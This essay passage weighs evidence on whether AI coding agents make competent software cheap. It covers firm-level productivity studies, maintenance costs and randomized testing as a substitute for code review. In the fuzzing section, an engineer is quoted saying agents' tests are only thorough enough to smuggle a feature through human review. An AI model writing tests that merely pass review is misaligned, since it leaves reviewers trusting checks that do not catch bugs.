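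Epoch AI found something similar in OpenAI's public Codex repository, where a small but growing share of one person's daily contributions would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI. Because these changes were accepted, they are good evidence that some competent work now takes engineers much less time. But three AI models estimated the hours, and nobody timed an engineer doing the same work.

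Data from a wider range of companies show less benefit. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared changes at firms that had adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, their developers wrote 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more pull requests. But the number of finished tasks and projects showed no statistically significant increase, and the results rule out a rise of more than 12 percent.

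Review seems to have held up most of the missing output. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Chen and Stratton found no sign that the typical task had grown, a change that could have hidden a real gain.

The paper's data came from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, and its funders included the Stripe Economics of AI Fellowship and Schmidt Sciences. Jellyfish checked the manuscript only for confidential information. A greater weakness is that the figures cover everyone at a firm, including people who rarely used the agents. The data also end before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra came out.

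MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study of individual developers that supports the same conclusion. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, but the number of projects by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match. The researchers expect better AI to relieve some of the human bottlenecks.

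### The cost of keeping the code

Willison's definition of good code includes being easy to change, which a buyer can't see on the day of delivery. There is little direct evidence of how agent-written systems hold up over years of changes, because most are less than two years old. In one of the few estimates, Software Improvement Group judged that a change to Cursor's browser would take about four times as long as in a well-built system.

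A fourfold increase in the cost of later changes can cancel a large initial saving. Suppose a program costs $10,000 to write by hand and $1,000 for each later change. If agents write it for $500 but each change then costs $4,000, the agents' version is still slightly cheaper after three changes ($12,500 against $13,000) but more expensive after four ($16,500 against $14,000).

The saving would last longer if agents also made later changes cheaply, which depends on how often they break what already works. Late in Carlini's project, nearly every new feature broke something, and agents in SWE-Milestone scored much lower when they had to build on their own earlier code. Luu has seen a milder version of this in his own projects. When he leaves a group of agents alone for several days, they usually still produce some useful work, but far less than when he checks on them daily. He writes that with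 hundreds or thousands of changes a day, anything left unprotected soon gets worse.

Lines of code and merged changes do not measure any of this. A firm that counts them will record the $500 program as a success and may not connect the expensive repairs that follow with how it bought the program.

### Replacing review with testing

Luu has the best reply to these objections. He accepts that people can't review all the code that agents write, but he doesn't think they need to. He spent the first decade of his career at Centaur, a processor design company where engineers normally didn't review each other's code. The company had about 20 designers and 20 test engineers, and about 1,000 machines tested their designs around the clock. Luu says it shipped less than one significant user-visible bug a year. When engineers once read all the code as an experiment, they found only a handful of bugs.

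Centaur's engineers wrote almost none of the tests by hand. They used randomized testing, or fuzzing, in which a program keeps generating new inputs and checks that some rule always holds. For a database that must survive a power cut, a fuzzer could write random data, cut the power at a random moment, restart the machine and check that every confirmed write is still there. It could repeat this thousands of times a night. Most software teams instead rerun the same tests for every change. Luu argues that a thousand different tests are more likely to find a bug than one test run a thousand times.

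About 80 percent of Centaur's machines generated and ran new tests. The rest reran old ones, including nearly every test that had ever exposed a bug. That collection grew until a full pass took three months, so engineers ran a ten-minute selection before each change.

Agents make this approach much easier to adopt. Luu reports that for most projects, a fuzzer written by an agent finds real and often serious bugs within minutes. Two programmers who tried the method found bugs in their own code, the major browsers and the HTML specification. Regehr likewise relied on random test programs to repair Claude's compiler.

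The method doesn't yet work without an expert. Luu finds that agents write poor tests unless someone directs them closely, and that their fuzzers miss basic cases. Em Chu, a compiler engineer, told him that agents' ordinary tests are just "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Luu has had groups of agents criticise each other's work, which helped, but he still needs outside feedback, from either a person or users who run into problems. In one of his systems, agents read customers' support requests and propose a fix and a test that would catch the bug if it returned. A person still reviews those fixes because Luu's employer requires it.

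Luu's evidence is also limited to one engineer's experience, without a controlled comparison. A processor has an unusually exact specification, so a fuzzer can tell whether a result is right. Luu says he has since tried the method on every kind of software people told him it wouldn't suit, and that it worked each time, but he gives few details.

Luu estimates that testing took up 55 percent of the engineers' effort at Centaur. He argues that other companies could get most of the benefit with less effort, because the main advantage comes from the efficiency of random tests. A good test system still costs money, mostly at the start. For example, two weeks of an engineer's time at $150 an hour is $12,000. That would far exceed the agent's $109 if the system were used for a single change, but spread over 200 changes it adds $60 to each.

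Testing can also enforce only what someone has managed to express as a rule. Luu points out that for almost any real problem, one program can be better than another even though both pass every test. He has repeatedly asked agents to build a strong player for a board game, where winning is easy to measure. Without guidance, they kept choosing approaches that couldn't work. Claude Fable could continue by itself only after he had corrected it 15 to 20 times. With his guidance, agents running older models had built a superhuman player in about five hours of his time.

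Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and its performance on open-ended ones. They also argue that the effects of AI will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what models can do. The firms Chen and Stratton studied are a small example, since they got more code but kept the same review process.

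### Where competent output is cheap

How far the claim holds depends mainly on how the buyer can recognise a good result.

| Kind of work | How the buyer can check it | Is competent output cheap? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or translating an existing program | Compare it with the original | Often, if the original's behaviour is all that matters |
| Small repairs in a well-tested project | Run the tests and read a short patch | Usually, with review as the main cost |
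| Small tools for personal use | Use them | Yes, if a failure does no harm |
| Large changes to an existing system | Review thousands of lines or write new tests | Attempts are cheap, but competent results usually aren't |
| Making a program faster | Time it, without knowing how fast it could be | Sometimes, if the agent finds the bottleneck |
| Software that must last for years | Wait | Nobody knows yet |

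Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has released an example of the first kind, an official emulator written by a large group of agents. It lets programmers test their software against a local copy of AWS services. Willison notes that the project had 29,684 commits in its first three weeks. Commit counts don't measure quality, as Cursor's browser showed. But the agents were imitating existing services, so AWS can check their work by sending the same request to the emulator and the real service and comparing the answers.

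Small personal tools take little work to make for a different reason. Luu makes online versions of board games to play with friends, spending anywhere from a few seconds to a few hours on each. He doesn't claim they are robust. They only have to work for one group of friends on one evening, and he is there to notice if a game breaks. The same code would not be competent output for a company with a million players, which would have to find the bugs before its customers did.

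Most systems work is closer to the expensive end of the table, because other software depends on it and its failures can stay hidden for months. A database team could move some of its work towards the cheap end by building the fuzzer that cuts the power, but it would first have to decide which writes the database is allowed to lose.
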